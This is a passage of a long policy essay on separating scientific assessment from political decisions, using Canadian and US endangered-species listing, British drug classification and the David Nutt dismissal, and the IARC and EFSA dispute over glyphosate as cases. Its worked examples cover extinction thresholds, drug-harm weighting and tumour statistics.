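One reading is that the separation succeeded. The cabinet could refuse to protect the porbeagle without claiming that the shark was safe, and COSEWIC did not have to soften its assessment to suit the fishing industry. After the government declined to list the cod, COSEWIC assessed them as endangered again. Mooers and colleagues could measure the cabinet's bias only because COSEWIC's advice and the legal list were both public. At OpenAI, by contrast, one committee handles both the assessment and the decision, so outsiders can't easily tell whether commercial concerns affected the assessment.

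On the other reading, the separation failed because the Act is meant to prevent extinction, and an accurate assessment alone doesn't do that. COSEWIC assessed the redside dace, a small freshwater fish, in 2007, but the government didn't list it until 2017, and two more of its populations disappeared in between. Listing might not have saved them. *Fixing the Canadian Species at Risk Act* cites a finding by the conservation group WWF that populations of listed species continued to fall, by an average of 28%, in the decade after listing. But until it listed the dace, the government had no duty under the Act to write a recovery strategy for it.

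The first reading is more convincing about refusals and the second about delays. A refusal is a dated decision with published reasons, so voters can at least blame someone for it. The Act doesn't require reasons for a delay, although the species goes without the same protection in either case. A government that wants to avoid an unpopular refusal can wait, and the default meant to prevent this has never taken effect. The main fault is the missing start date, which Parliament could fix without changing who assesses and who decides.

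*Fixing the Canadian Species at Risk Act* proposes a bigger change, requiring the government to list every species COSEWIC recommends and to consider costs only when it decides how to protect them. Ontario had a law of this kind, though business groups lobbied against automatic listing there. The proposal would end refusals and delays at the listing stage. But because the assessment would then decide whether a species is listed, fishing companies would have a much stronger reason to attack it, and the government would have a reason to appoint more cautious members to COSEWIC. The COSEWIC co-chair points out that earlier versions of the federal bill included automatic listing and never passed.

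A milder alternative in the same article would automatically forbid new harmful activities while a species waits for a decision. The cabinet could still refuse to list the species, but companies that oppose listing would no longer benefit from a long consultation.

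## The US Endangered Species Act

Under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, the agency that assesses a species also decides whether to list it, and it may not consider costs in that decision. Canada's cabinet, by contrast, can accept that a species is endangered and still refuse to list it because protection would cost too much. In the United States, the Fish and Wildlife Service covers land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service covers most marine ones. The Act gives the decisions to the Secretaries of the Interior and Commerce, who have delegated them to the heads of these two agencies.

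The Act has two categories. An endangered species is "in danger of extinction" in all or a significant portion of its range. A threatened species is likely to become endangered "within the foreseeable future".

### From petition to listing

Anyone can petition an agency to list a species, and the agencies can also start the process themselves. The agency first decides whether the petition contains substantial information that listing may be warranted. It should do this within 90 days where practicable, without looking beyond the petition, according to Mondaq's *Complying With The Endangered Species Act*.

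If the petition passes, the agency reviews the species' status. Within 12 months of receiving the petition, it must find that listing is warranted, not warranted, or warranted but precluded by other listing work. After a "warranted" finding it publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. It then normally has a year to list the species or withdraw the proposal, and can take six more months if there is substantial disagreement about the data.

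The U.S. Code tells the agency to decide whether a species is endangered or threatened because of any of five factors:

- present or threatened damage to its habitat or range;
- overuse for commerce, recreation, science or education;
- disease or predation;
- inadequate existing regulation;
- other natural or human causes.

These are causes of danger, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for any of them, such as how far a population must fall or how much habitat a species must lose before it qualifies.

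The agency must also work with the data it has. The D.C. Circuit (2000), a federal appeals court, held that a district judge had exceeded his authority by ordering the government to count goshawks, a kind of forest hawk. The Act has no equivalent of IUCN's Data Deficient category, so a poorly studied species usually stays off the list unless the agency can make a case from the available evidence.

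### The word "solely"

The U.S. Code requires the agency to make listing decisions "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". Congress added "solely" in 1982 because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it wanted a biological decision that took no account of economic factors. "Commercial data" meant information about trade in a species, such as how many skins dealers had sold.

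The Interior Department claimed that the new wording would still let it apply Executive Order 12291, President Reagan's order requiring cost-benefit analysis of regulations. A congressional committee rejected this claim in a report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Endangered Species Act and "Sound Science"*. The committee said that the agency could only list a species as endangered, list it as threatened or not list it, and that economics had no place in that choice.

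The agencies' own regulations used to add that they made these decisions "without reference to possible economic or other impacts of such determination". The first Trump administration deleted those 11 words in 2019, and the Biden administration restored them in 2024. In November 2025 the agencies proposed deleting them again, arguing in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, that the shorter text follows the Act more closely.

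The agencies do not appear to have published a final version by the end of November 2026, so the 2024 wording seems to still be in force. In June, *White House tees up review of endangered species regulations* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a set of rules that touched on economic analyses, probably including this one. The rules that the Fish and Wildlife Service completed in July concern what happens after a species is listed. A federal court also upheld two listing and habitat provisions in March, but the plaintiffs had mainly attacked wording that survived from 2019, which does not include the 11 words.

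Lawyers and officials disagree about what the deletion would do. The National Agricultural Law Center thinks it would let the agencies consider economic impacts when deciding whether to list a species. But Gary Frazer, a senior Fish and Wildlife Service official, said of the 2019 version that the agencies could publish cost figures to inform the public but would still decide on the science alone (Good Morning America, *Trump administration weakens endangered species rules, advocates say*). *Trump admin revives idea of allowing FYI cost studies in ESA listings* (Doyle, 2025) describes the 2025 proposal in much the same way.

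Frazer's reading fits the statute better, since the word "solely" would remain and the 1982 committee explained what it meant by it. But the official who signs a listing would probably have seen the cost figure, as would the companies and politicians lobbying that official. A court could easily strike down a decision that cited the cost, but it would have much more trouble with one in which the cost had only made the official more skeptical of an already doubtful study.

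### Where costs come back

Costs can openly influence decisions once a species is on the list. Endangered species automatically get the Act's full protection, including a ban on killing or harming them without a permit. Until August 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service gave threatened species most of the same protection by default. National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026) describes how the service ended this default for species listed as threatened after 20 August. The service must now write a separate rule for each of these species and consider the economic impact in doing so. It intends to issue each rule together with the listing but is not required to, so a species could be newly listed as threatened with no ban on killing it.

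In *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service defends the change by saying that the old default wrongly treated threatened species as endangered. That is a fair point about a law with two categories, but the change also gives landowners and conservationists more reason to fight over which category a species belongs in. Such fights already happen. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, sued to have the streaked horned lark moved from threatened to endangered, and a judge ordered the service to reconsider. In late November the service kept the bird as threatened, according to KLCC's *2 Northwest salamander species recommended for Endangered Species Act protections* (2026).

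The agencies must also consider costs when they designate critical habitat, the areas a species needs for its conservation. Federal agencies may not authorise or pay for projects that are likely to destroy this habitat. Under the other July rule, the Fish and Wildlife Service must consider excluding an area if someone gives credible evidence of a meaningful economic impact. It must exclude the area if the benefits of exclusion are greater than those of designation, unless the species would go extinct as a result. This exception is a lax kind of acceptance criterion, because habitat can still be excluded for economic reasons when its loss would leave the species much worse off but not extinct.

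Section 7 of the Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can exempt a project. According to Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act Updates* (2026), on 31 March 2026 the committee exempted all oil and gas exploration, development and production in the Gulf of Mexico, its first exemption on national security grounds. Like a Canadian refusal, the exemption did not change the scientific finding, and nobody had to claim that the Gulf's whales and turtles were safe.

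In a "warranted but precluded" finding, the agency concludes that a species qualifies for listing but that more urgent listings come first. A shortage of money and staff can thus keep a species off the list and without the Act's protection, even though the agency agrees that it is in danger. The agency must show that it is making expeditious progress on the more urgent listings, and it must reconsider the species every year.

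Agencies can also miss their deadlines. In November 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed listing six species, including two salamanders and Blanding's turtle, that conservation groups had petitioned to list between 2007 and 2012. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026) says the administration had finalized only three listings in nearly two years, all under court order, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. Unlike Canada's deadline, the American one runs from a fixed date, the day the petition arrives. The service still missed it by more than a decade, so a clear start date mainly helps people who can afford to sue.

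### Species Status Assessments

The Fish and Wildlife Service tries to keep its science separate from its listing decisions. *Development of a Species Status Assessment Process for Decisions under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Smith et al., 2018) describes a scientific report that the service now prepares before making those decisions. Critics had asked for a clearer line between science and policy, and for more consistent assessments across species.

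A Species Status Assessment has three stages. Assessors describe what the species needs to survive and reproduce, then its current condition and the likely causes, and then its future condition under several plausible scenarios. They judge its condition by three properties. Resiliency is the ability of populations to withstand ordinary random disturbances, such as a dry year. Redundancy means having enough populations, spread widely enough, for the species to survive a catastrophe in one place. Representation is the genetic and ecological variety that lets a species adapt to change.

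Suppose a salamander species lives in 12 streams. The assessors forecast that after 50 years it will remain in nine if logging stops, six if logging continues as now, and two if logging increases and the climate warms quickly. They combine these scenarios in a population model and get a 15% chance of extinction within 50 years. The assessment does not recommend a category. The service's managers decide that separately.

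Smith and colleagues argue that this separation makes it easier for outside experts, such as state biologists, to contribute to the science without taking part in the policy decision. It also resembles the Red Book committee's 1983 recommendation to distinguish the two conceptually within a single organisation. One agency still writes both documents, but a reader can at least compare them.

### The missing cut-off

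The managers now have to decide whether a 15% chance of extinction within 50 years puts the salamander "in danger of extinction". The Act specifies neither a probability nor a time period. IUCN's criteria include both, but US agencies don't have to use them.

If the salamander's risk of extinction is constant, it is about 0.32% a year (1 − 0.85^(1/50)), or 6.3% over 20 years. Suppose one official thinks a species is in danger if it has at least a 10% chance of extinction within 50 years. Another thinks the term applies only to species close to disappearing, with at least a 20% chance within 20 years.

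| Reading of "in danger of extinction" | The salamander's risk over that period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% within 50 years | 15% | Endangered |
| At least 20% within 20 years | 6.3% | Not endangered |

The second official wouldn't list the salamander as threatened either, because a threatened species must be likely to become endangered and this one's yearly risk isn't expected to rise. The salamander therefore gets either the Act's strongest protection or none, depending on which official decides, even though both use the same estimate. More fieldwork might change the 15%, but it couldn't show which official was right about the word "danger".

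The Fish and Wildlife Service has leaned towards the second reading. In a 2010 memo about the polar bear, it took "in danger of extinction" to mean on the brink of extinction in the wild, without saying what probability that implied.

"Foreseeable future" is just as open to interpretation. Under the current regulation, it extends as far as the agencies can make "reasonably reliable predictions" about threats and a species' responses to them, and they don't have to state a number of years. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing Endangered and Threatened Species* (2025) proposes restoring the 2019 text, under which the foreseeable future would extend only as far as the agencies can reasonably determine that the threats and responses are "likely".

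The two versions could lead to different decisions, although the agencies call them largely the same. Suppose climate models reliably predict a 40% chance that drought will dry up most of the salamander's streams in 40 years. The prediction is reliable, but the loss probably won't happen, so an agency could count the threat under the current text and might leave it out under the proposed one. This change may well affect more species than the 11 words about economic impacts, though it has attracted less comment.

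### Unstated decision rules

Without a cut-off, people fill the gap in their own ways. Cummings and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit decision framing as an unrecognized source of confusion in endangered species classification*, drew on their experience of how classification works in practice. Biologists, managers and outside groups often had different ideas of what kind of decision they were making, and some individuals seemed unsure themselves. The researchers describe five versions:

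- putting a species in the right bin, by comparing its status with a policy threshold and allowing for the cost of mistakes;
- doing right by a species over time, since the agency can classify it again later;
- saving the most species on a limited budget, which means classifying many species together;
- weighing extinction risk against other objectives, including economic ones;
- classifying strategically, so that the prospect of a listing encourages people to negotiate conservation measures.

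Three biologists could accept the 15% estimate and still give different advice about the salamander. The first might list it because 15% is above her threshold. The second might leave it off because the same money would save three other species. The third might want to wait because a timber company has offered to leave the trees along the streams if the service doesn't list it. If they were all asked "Is it endangered?", their answers wouldn't show that they were answering different questions.

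The fourth version is hard to reconcile with the word "solely", but even the first requires a value judgement. If an official thinks that missing an endangered species is four times as bad as listing a safe one, she should list a species whenever the chance that it qualifies is above 20% (1 ÷ (1 + 4)). If she thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Officials can't derive this ratio from biology, and the Act doesn't specify it. Cummings and colleagues described patterns they had seen, so their paper doesn't show how common each version is.

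The law professor Holly Doremus had blamed the science mandate itself two decades earlier. In *Listing Decisions Under the Endangered Species Act* (1997), she argued that science alone can't decide which groups of animals deserve separate protection, or how much risk of extinction is acceptable and over what period. Agencies have to decide these questions anyway, and because the law requires them to use only science, they have a strong reason to present their choices as scientific findings. The public then can't debate those choices, and people who dislike a decision attack the biology instead.

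The argument for the mandate is that it stops officials from trading a species away for an unnamed economic benefit and gives judges a standard they can enforce. That was roughly what Congress wanted in 1982. The salamander case suggests that Doremus is right about the hidden choices, but agencies could disclose them and still keep the ban on considering costs. An agency could announce, as a policy decision, that it will treat a 10% risk of extinction within 50 years as danger, and apply that cut-off to every species regardless of what protecting it would cost.

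Legal 500's *Permitting Reform Bill Would Amend ESA* (2026) describes a Senate bill, S. 5653, that would define the "best scientific and commercial data available" and tell agencies to apply such data "without policy-driven bias". The definition would cover how agencies use evidence, but it would not set how much danger the evidence has to show.

### The wolverine

The wolverine, a large relative of the weasel, dens in deep snow that lasts into spring. In 2010 the Fish and Wildlife Service found that listing wolverines in the United States outside Alaska, where perhaps 300 were living, was warranted but precluded. In February 2013 it proposed to list them as threatened. Climate projections suggested that their snowy habitat would shrink by 31% by about 2045 and by 63% by about 2085.

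Some scientific reviewers doubted that anyone knew how strongly wolverines depended on late snow, and the service took the extra six months that the Act allows. In August 2014 it withdrew the proposal. It accepted that the climate was warming and that snow would decline, but said it couldn't tell whether the snow would disappear from the places where wolverines den, or how that would affect their numbers. A regional director had overruled service biologists who had recommended listing. Both sides had the same studies but disagreed about how much evidence was enough to list the species.

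Conservation groups sued, and in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell* (2016) a federal judge in Montana overturned the withdrawal. He held that the service had asked for more precision about the effects of climate change than the best available science could provide, and that it had to act at "the earliest possible, defensible point in time". He also suspected that pressure from a few western states had influenced the withdrawal.

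The judge had in effect ruled on the standard of proof. Another federal court did something similar in March 2026, in a case about section 7. National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026) reports that the court struck down a rule under which the agencies counted a project's harmful effects only if they were "reasonably certain to occur". The court thought the rule conflicted with the duty to use the best available data, because it excluded harms that were likely but less than reasonably certain. Judges have thus used the science clause to limit how much proof an agency can demand, a policy question the clause doesn't mention.

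The service withdrew the wolverine proposal a second time in October 2020, after a new assessment concluded that enough snow would remain. In 2022 a court sent the case back again and gave the service 18 months to decide. The service listed the wolverine as threatened in November 2023, more than ten years after the first proposal.

Changes of government explain only part of this. The first proposal and the first withdrawal both came under President Obama, and researchers learned more about wolverines and snow over the decade. The design of the law also matters. Canada's government delayed listing wolverines too, and said openly that it needed to consult northern wildlife boards. An American official worried about the western states' objections couldn't lawfully give that as a reason, but could call the evidence about snow too uncertain. Nobody has proved that this happened in 2014, but the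 written justification would have looked much the same whether the decision was political or made by a cautious scientist.

Because the agency had to give scientific reasons, a judge could check them, which Canadians have found much harder to do with their cabinet's economic reasons. This protection depends on the agency continuing to defend its listing. The service listed the dunes sagebrush lizard as endangered under President Biden, and Texas challenged the decision in court. Law360's *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing* reports that a federal judge has approved a settlement in which the service agreed to scrap the listing, despite protests from the group that had sought the listing. Because Texas and the service no longer disagreed, the judge never had to decide how much danger the lizard was in.

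## Disputes over British drug classes and glyphosate

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts controlled drugs in class A, B or C, and the class determines the maximum penalty. Possessing a class A drug such as heroin carries up to seven years in prison, compared with five for class B and two for class C. The law doesn't define the classes by harm, and ministers don't have to justify a drug's class by science alone, whereas American wildlife agencies must justify listing a species by biology alone.

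The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* also created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Ministers must consult the council before they change a drug's class, but they can reject its advice, and Parliament has to approve the change. Under the Act, the Secretary of State (in practice the home secretary) appoints the council's 20 or more members and chooses the chair. The council still works this way. Its official web page, *Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*, lists a government-commissioned updated review of ketamine's harms from January 2026.

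### Cannabis and the dismissal of David Nutt

In 2004 the government moved cannabis from class B to class C, as the council had advised. It later asked the council to look again, because stronger varieties known as skunk had spread and some studies linked cannabis with psychosis. The council reported in 2008 that cannabis probably contributed to psychotic illness, but only weakly, and most members wanted to leave it in class C. Home Secretary Jacqui Smith rejected this advice, and cannabis returned to class B in January 2009. The change raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five but left the maximum for supply at 14 years.

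Smith argued that ministers should err on the side of caution while the long-term effects of stronger cannabis were uncertain. She also mentioned public perception and the needs of the police. This was precautionary classification with other policy reasons added, and the Act allowed both.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council by then. He had already annoyed Smith with an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. In October 2009 a research charity published a lecture in which he criticised the cannabis decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. He cited an estimate that about 5,000 young men would have to avoid cannabis to prevent one case of schizophrenia. The next day Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, told him to resign. Johnson argued that Nutt couldn't be a government adviser and also campaign against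 government policy. Several council members resigned in protest.

Johnson had a reasonable point about penalties, which are for ministers and Parliament to choose, and Nutt's lecture did go beyond estimating harm. But much of the lecture was about how dangerous the drugs were, which the government had appointed him to advise on. If a chair can lose the job for repeating an estimate in public, the next chair has a reason to keep quiet or soften the estimate.

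The class letters made the clash more likely because a British drug has only one letter, which sets the penalty but which most people also read as a statement of how harmful the drug is. Ministers wanted the letter to send a message about danger. Once they had chosen B partly for reasons other than harm, Nutt could hardly explain the council's estimate without seeming to attack the government's message. In Canada, the experts' finding that a shark is endangered remains on a separate public record even when the cabinet refuses to list the shark.

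In 2010 the government published principles for scientific advice that recognised advisers' academic freedom. A year later Parliament removed the rule that the council must include people experienced in medicine, pharmacy, chemistry and several other named fields. This gave ministers more freedom to choose who makes the estimate.

### Sixteen kinds of harm in one score

After his dismissal, Nutt founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, now called Drug Science. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes how the committee's members and two invited specialists met for a day to score 20 drugs. Leslie King, a co-author of the paper, had resigned from the council. The group used multicriteria decision analysis, a method for combining different kinds of considerations into one number.

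The group scored each drug on 16 criteria. Nine were harms to the user, such as death, dependence and loss of relationships, and seven were harms to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost. On each criterion, the most harmful drug got 100 and the rest got scores relative to it. The group then weighted the criteria by comparing the gap between 0 and 100 on one with the same gap on another, asking how big the difference in harm was and how much they cared about it. A drug's total is the sum of its 16 scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

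| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Tobacco scored 26 and cannabis 20. Ecstasy and LSD, both in class A, scored 9 and 7. The researchers concluded that the scores matched the legal classes poorly.

The method uses a single weight to combine the size of a difference in harm, which is a factual question, with how much to care about it, which is a value judgement. In a hypothetical example, drug P often kills its users but seldom affects anyone else, while drug Q is less deadly to users but causes many assaults.

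| | Deaths of users | Harm to others | Total with weights 60% and 40% | Total with weights 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug P | 100 | 30 | 72 | 58 |
| Drug Q | 40 | 100 | 64 | 76 |

Two experts could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about which drug is worse. If a law put every drug with a total of 70 or more in class A, only P would qualify under the first set of weights and only Q under the second. The ranking reverses when the weight on users' deaths passes about 54%. Someone who thinks adults may take risks with their own lives would give these deaths less weight than someone who thinks addiction leaves users little choice.

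In the real ranking, harms to users had 46% of the total weight and harms to others 54%. By the scores in the table, crack would overtake alcohol if the users' share rose to about 70%. Nutt and colleagues tested changes of this kind and judged the ranking stable, because it took a large change in the weights to move the top drugs. Small disagreements about the weights are therefore unlikely to change the top of the ranking, but a person who cares mainly about overdoses and addiction might plausibly choose 70%. An earlier ranking by Nutt and others, from 2007, gave nine criteria equal weight and put alcohol fifth, behind heroin, cocaine, barbiturates and street methadone. The two rankings used different criteria as well as different weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either.

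Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson, who study drug policy, objected in 2011 that no ranking of this kind could tell a government how to classify drugs. Part of the harm comes from the law. Heroin users overdose partly because they don't know how strong an illegal dose is, and some steal because prohibition keeps the price high. Alcohol does more damage because shops sell it everywhere. A minister needs to know how much reclassifying a drug would change its harm, and a score for its present harm doesn't measure that. It's also unclear how far a high total reflects the danger to each user or the number of users.

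The researchers had conceded some of this in their original article, writing that a drug's availability and legal status affect its harms, that an ideal model would separate the harm done by the drug from the harm done by controlling it, and that they had scored no benefits. Nutt replied to the critics that an imperfect ranking was better than none, because governments already rank drugs when they assign them to classes. On its page for the study, *MCDA Comparison of Drug and Alcohol Harms in the UK*, Drug Science says that Nutt and colleagues wanted to make it easier to compare drugs' harms with the controls on them. A later panel of European experts produced a very similar ranking.

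This is a good defence of writing the scores down, but it doesn't make the total a scientific measurement. Agreement between two panels of drug experts may only mean that drug experts have similar priorities. The group could have solved part of the problem by publishing the 16 scores as its estimate and letting ministers or a sample of the public set the weights. Readers would then have seen how many of the surprising results held under different weights.

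### Two findings about glyphosate

In the glyphosate dispute, values enter through rules about which studies count and how strong a result must be, rather than through explicit weights. Glyphosate is the world's most widely used herbicide and the active ingredient in Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

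People involved in the dispute have written the most detailed explanations of it. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) defend the European assessment in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. All of them worked for EFSA or for the German institute that prepared the assessment's first draft. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022) give the critics' explanation in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*. One of them, Christopher Portier, advised IARC's experts and later worked as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto.

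Most parts of the disagreement contain a scientific question together with a choice that science can't settle.

| Subject | Scientific question | Rule or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard or risk | How much glyphosate people take in, and what that dose does | Whether the assessor's job includes estimating risk |
| Studies admitted | Whether a particular study was sound | Whether to rely on studies that outsiders can't read |
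| Substance or product | How toxic the other ingredients are | Which of them to classify |
| Animal tumours | Whether glyphosate caused them | How strong and how consistent the results must be |
| Human studies | Whether bias or chance explains the association | How much remaining doubt to allow |

### Hazard and risk

IARC assesses hazard and doesn't estimate how many people will get cancer at ordinary exposures, while regulators assess risk. Journalists and officials have often used this difference in mandates to explain the glyphosate dispute. Chartres and colleagues reject it as a main cause because EFSA also made a finding about hazard, which contradicted IARC's.

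The distinction does explain why a third result is compatible with IARC's finding. In 2016 a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency couldn't rule out that very high doses of glyphosate cause cancer in mice, but it judged a cancer risk from food unlikely.

People eat far less glyphosate than the mice were given. EFSA set the acceptable daily intake at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight by dividing the highest dose that did no observed harm to pregnant rabbits, 50 milligrams, by a safety factor of 100. Using tests of food sold in Europe, Tarazona and colleagues estimated long-term intake at no more than 0.6% of the acceptable level, or 0.003 milligrams. One of the disputed groups of mice got 1,000 milligrams a day, more than 300,000 times as much.

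This comparison is reassuring only if there is a dose below which glyphosate does no harm. Toxicologists often don't assume a safe dose for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA directly, and IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate damages genetic material. EFSA disagreed, so the risk estimate for food still depends on this part of the hazard dispute. Farm workers are also exposed to far more glyphosate than shoppers are, and EFSA's assessment called for protective equipment for people who spray it.

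### Which studies count

IARC uses only publicly available evidence, which severely limited the animal cancer studies it could consider. Only one published study had tested pure glyphosate in rats, and it found no significant increase in tumours. Manufacturers had paid for almost all the other studies and submitted them to regulators. IARC used those that earlier official reviews had summarised, two in mice and four in rats. EFSA had the full reports and five more studies that it considered valid.

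EFSA therefore had more data, but anyone could check IARC's evidence. More data should normally give a better estimate, as long as nobody has reason to distrust the people who produced it. Whether they do depends on how much they trust a company to report results that would hurt its sales, which isn't a scientific question in the usual sense.

Regulators rely on Good Laboratory Practice, a standard for how laboratories run and document tests. *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate*, a 2015 industry-sponsored review of 14 rodent studies, gives a study the top mark for reliability if it follows this standard and the official test guidelines. The standard makes fraud and careless record-keeping harder, but university scientists seldom follow it, so scoring studies this way can also give manufacturers' studies more weight.

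*Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* criticises this rule and reports that only about 1% of the industry's tests for genetic damage were positive. In another count, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook found that about 70% of the published tests IARC used were positive. Industry bias could explain part of the gap, and so could journals' preference for positive results. Many academic researchers also tested commercial products or species that the industry's tests didn't cover.

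The excluded studies also raised scientific questions. EFSA dropped one mouse study because of a probable viral infection in the colony, and one rat study because its report didn't give the batch or purity of the chemical. A critic could dispute the infection by examining the tissue, but no laboratory result could settle whether regulators should use secret data.

### The pure substance and the product

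Farmers spray products that contain glyphosate and other ingredients, such as surfactants, which help the liquid stick to leaves. IARC evaluated glyphosate together with these products, while EFSA evaluated glyphosate alone and left the evaluation of each product to national authorities.

Some of the other ingredients in glyphosate herbicides are much more toxic than glyphosate. Tarazona and colleagues report that one family of surfactants, polyethoxylated tallowamines, is several orders of magnitude more poisonous to cells. *Genotoxic activity of glyphosate and co-formulants in glyphosate-based herbicides* describes an experiment in which low concentrations of Roundup increased a sign of chromosome damage in human white blood cells.

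A regulator that wants to remove the harmful ingredient needs tests of each ingredient, but a farmer needs to know whether the mixture in the tank is dangerous, and a finding about pure glyphosate doesn't show that. Studies of farmers can't separate the ingredients' effects, because they record only that someone used a glyphosate product. Still, Chartres and colleagues don't consider the difference between pure glyphosate and the products a main cause of the split, and IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate itself causes genetic damage.

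### Four mice with tumours

Both sides attribute much of the disagreement to how they weighed the animal studies. In one study, researchers fed male mice glyphosate for two years and looked for haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels.

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Mice with haemangiosarcoma |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 50 |
| 100 | 0 of 50 |
| 300 | 0 of 50 |
| 1,000 | 4 of 50 |

A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed mice. If glyphosate had no effect and four tumours appeared at random among the 100 mice in the top and bottom rows, all four would be in the top-dose group about 5.9% of the time:

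(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 0.059

This just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. A trend test uses all four groups and asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If the four tumours appeared at random among all 200 mice, the chance of finding every one in the top-dose group would be only about 0.4%:

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.0036

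The tumours in the same four mice are therefore significant under the trend test but not under the pairwise test. IARC counted the trend, while EFSA gave weight to the lack of a significant pairwise result. Chartres and colleagues object that the cancer guidelines of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also cleared glyphosate, treat significance in either test as enough to reject chance as the explanation. Requiring significance in both makes it more likely that a real carcinogen will be missed.

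EFSA's caution about trends has a scientific basis, because each study checks many organs in both sexes. In 20 independent tests of a harmless chemical at the 5% standard, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tarazona and colleagues therefore looked for the same tumour in the other mouse studies. In one study, one of 51 mice given a dose of 810 milligrams had it, compared with two of 51 undosed mice. In another, none of the 49 mice given 4,841 milligrams had it. They also pointed out that four cases in 50 was within the range the laboratory had previously seen in undosed mice.

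Chartres and colleagues reply that one should not expect raw tumour counts from different laboratories to match, because the animals, diets and length of exposure varied. They cite a pooled analysis that adjusted for such differences and found many of the tumours consistent across studies. IARC's rules also discourage using undosed mice from earlier experiments to dismiss a significant difference between dosed and undosed mice in the same experiment. Whether the earlier mice are a fair comparison is largely a scientific question that depends on how similar they were to the mice in the current experiment.

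The assessors also disagreed about extreme doses. Kidney tumours appeared in three of 50 male mice at 4,841 milligrams, nearly five times the recommended maximum for such studies, and these mice were visibly unwell. Poisoned tissue can produce tumours as it regrows, so EFSA discounted the result. This is biologically plausible for the kidney tumours, but it doesn't apply to the haemangiosarcomas, which appeared at 1,000 milligrams in mice with no clear signs of poisoning.

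The human evidence was weaker, and both bodies used the same studies. Some compared people who had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, with people who didn't, and found that more of the patients had used glyphosate. The one large study that followed farmers over time found no clear effect. Portier (2016) gives its relative risk as 1.1, with a range of 0.7 to 1.9, which is compatible with anything from a 30% lower risk to a 90% higher one. IARC called the human evidence "limited", meaning that a causal link was credible but chance and bias remained possible. Most of EFSA's experts called it "very limited" and too weak for a classification, although European law uses IARC's definition of "limited".

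EFSA is sometimes stricter than IARC. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both the EU and IARC had assessed. About half had equivalent classifications, the EU was stricter on 14, and IARC was stricter on 11.

### Regulators and courts up to late 2026

The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for five years in 2017. *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides* reports that the European Parliament opposed the renewal and wanted approvals to rest on published, independent studies. In 2019 an EU court overturned EFSA's refusal to release parts of the industry studies, and a new law required companies' studies to be made public in future applications.

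*Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance glyphosate* describes how four countries jointly carried out the first assessment for the next renewal and EFSA reviewed it. EFSA reported no critical areas of concern in 2023. The member states couldn't agree, so the Commission extended the approval for ten years, to December 2033.

California requires warnings on products containing chemicals IARC classifies as carcinogens, so IARC's 2015 classification of glyphosate led almost automatically to a legal duty to warn. A federal appeals court blocked the warning in 2023 because the state could not force companies to endorse a disputed claim. In 2022 the same court had rejected the EPA's finding that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer, partly because the agency had not followed its own cancer guidelines, and the agency had to reconsider.

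It was still doing so on 25 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Monsanto against John Durnell, a Missouri man with non-Hodgkin lymphoma who had won damages because Roundup carried no cancer warning. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) explains that federal pesticide law bars claims like Durnell's if the EPA has approved the label without requiring a warning. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned in the majority opinion that Durnell's claim would add a labelling requirement to the federal one (quoted in OPB, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*, 2026).

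The ruling was about who decides on label warnings, and it left open whether glyphosate causes cancer. A civil jury decides whether a product more likely than not caused an illness and can weigh IARC's evidence for itself, but the EPA's judgement on warnings now overrides the jury's. Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* reported in July that Bayer was already using the ruling to ask a federal judge to end nearly 4,000 cases.

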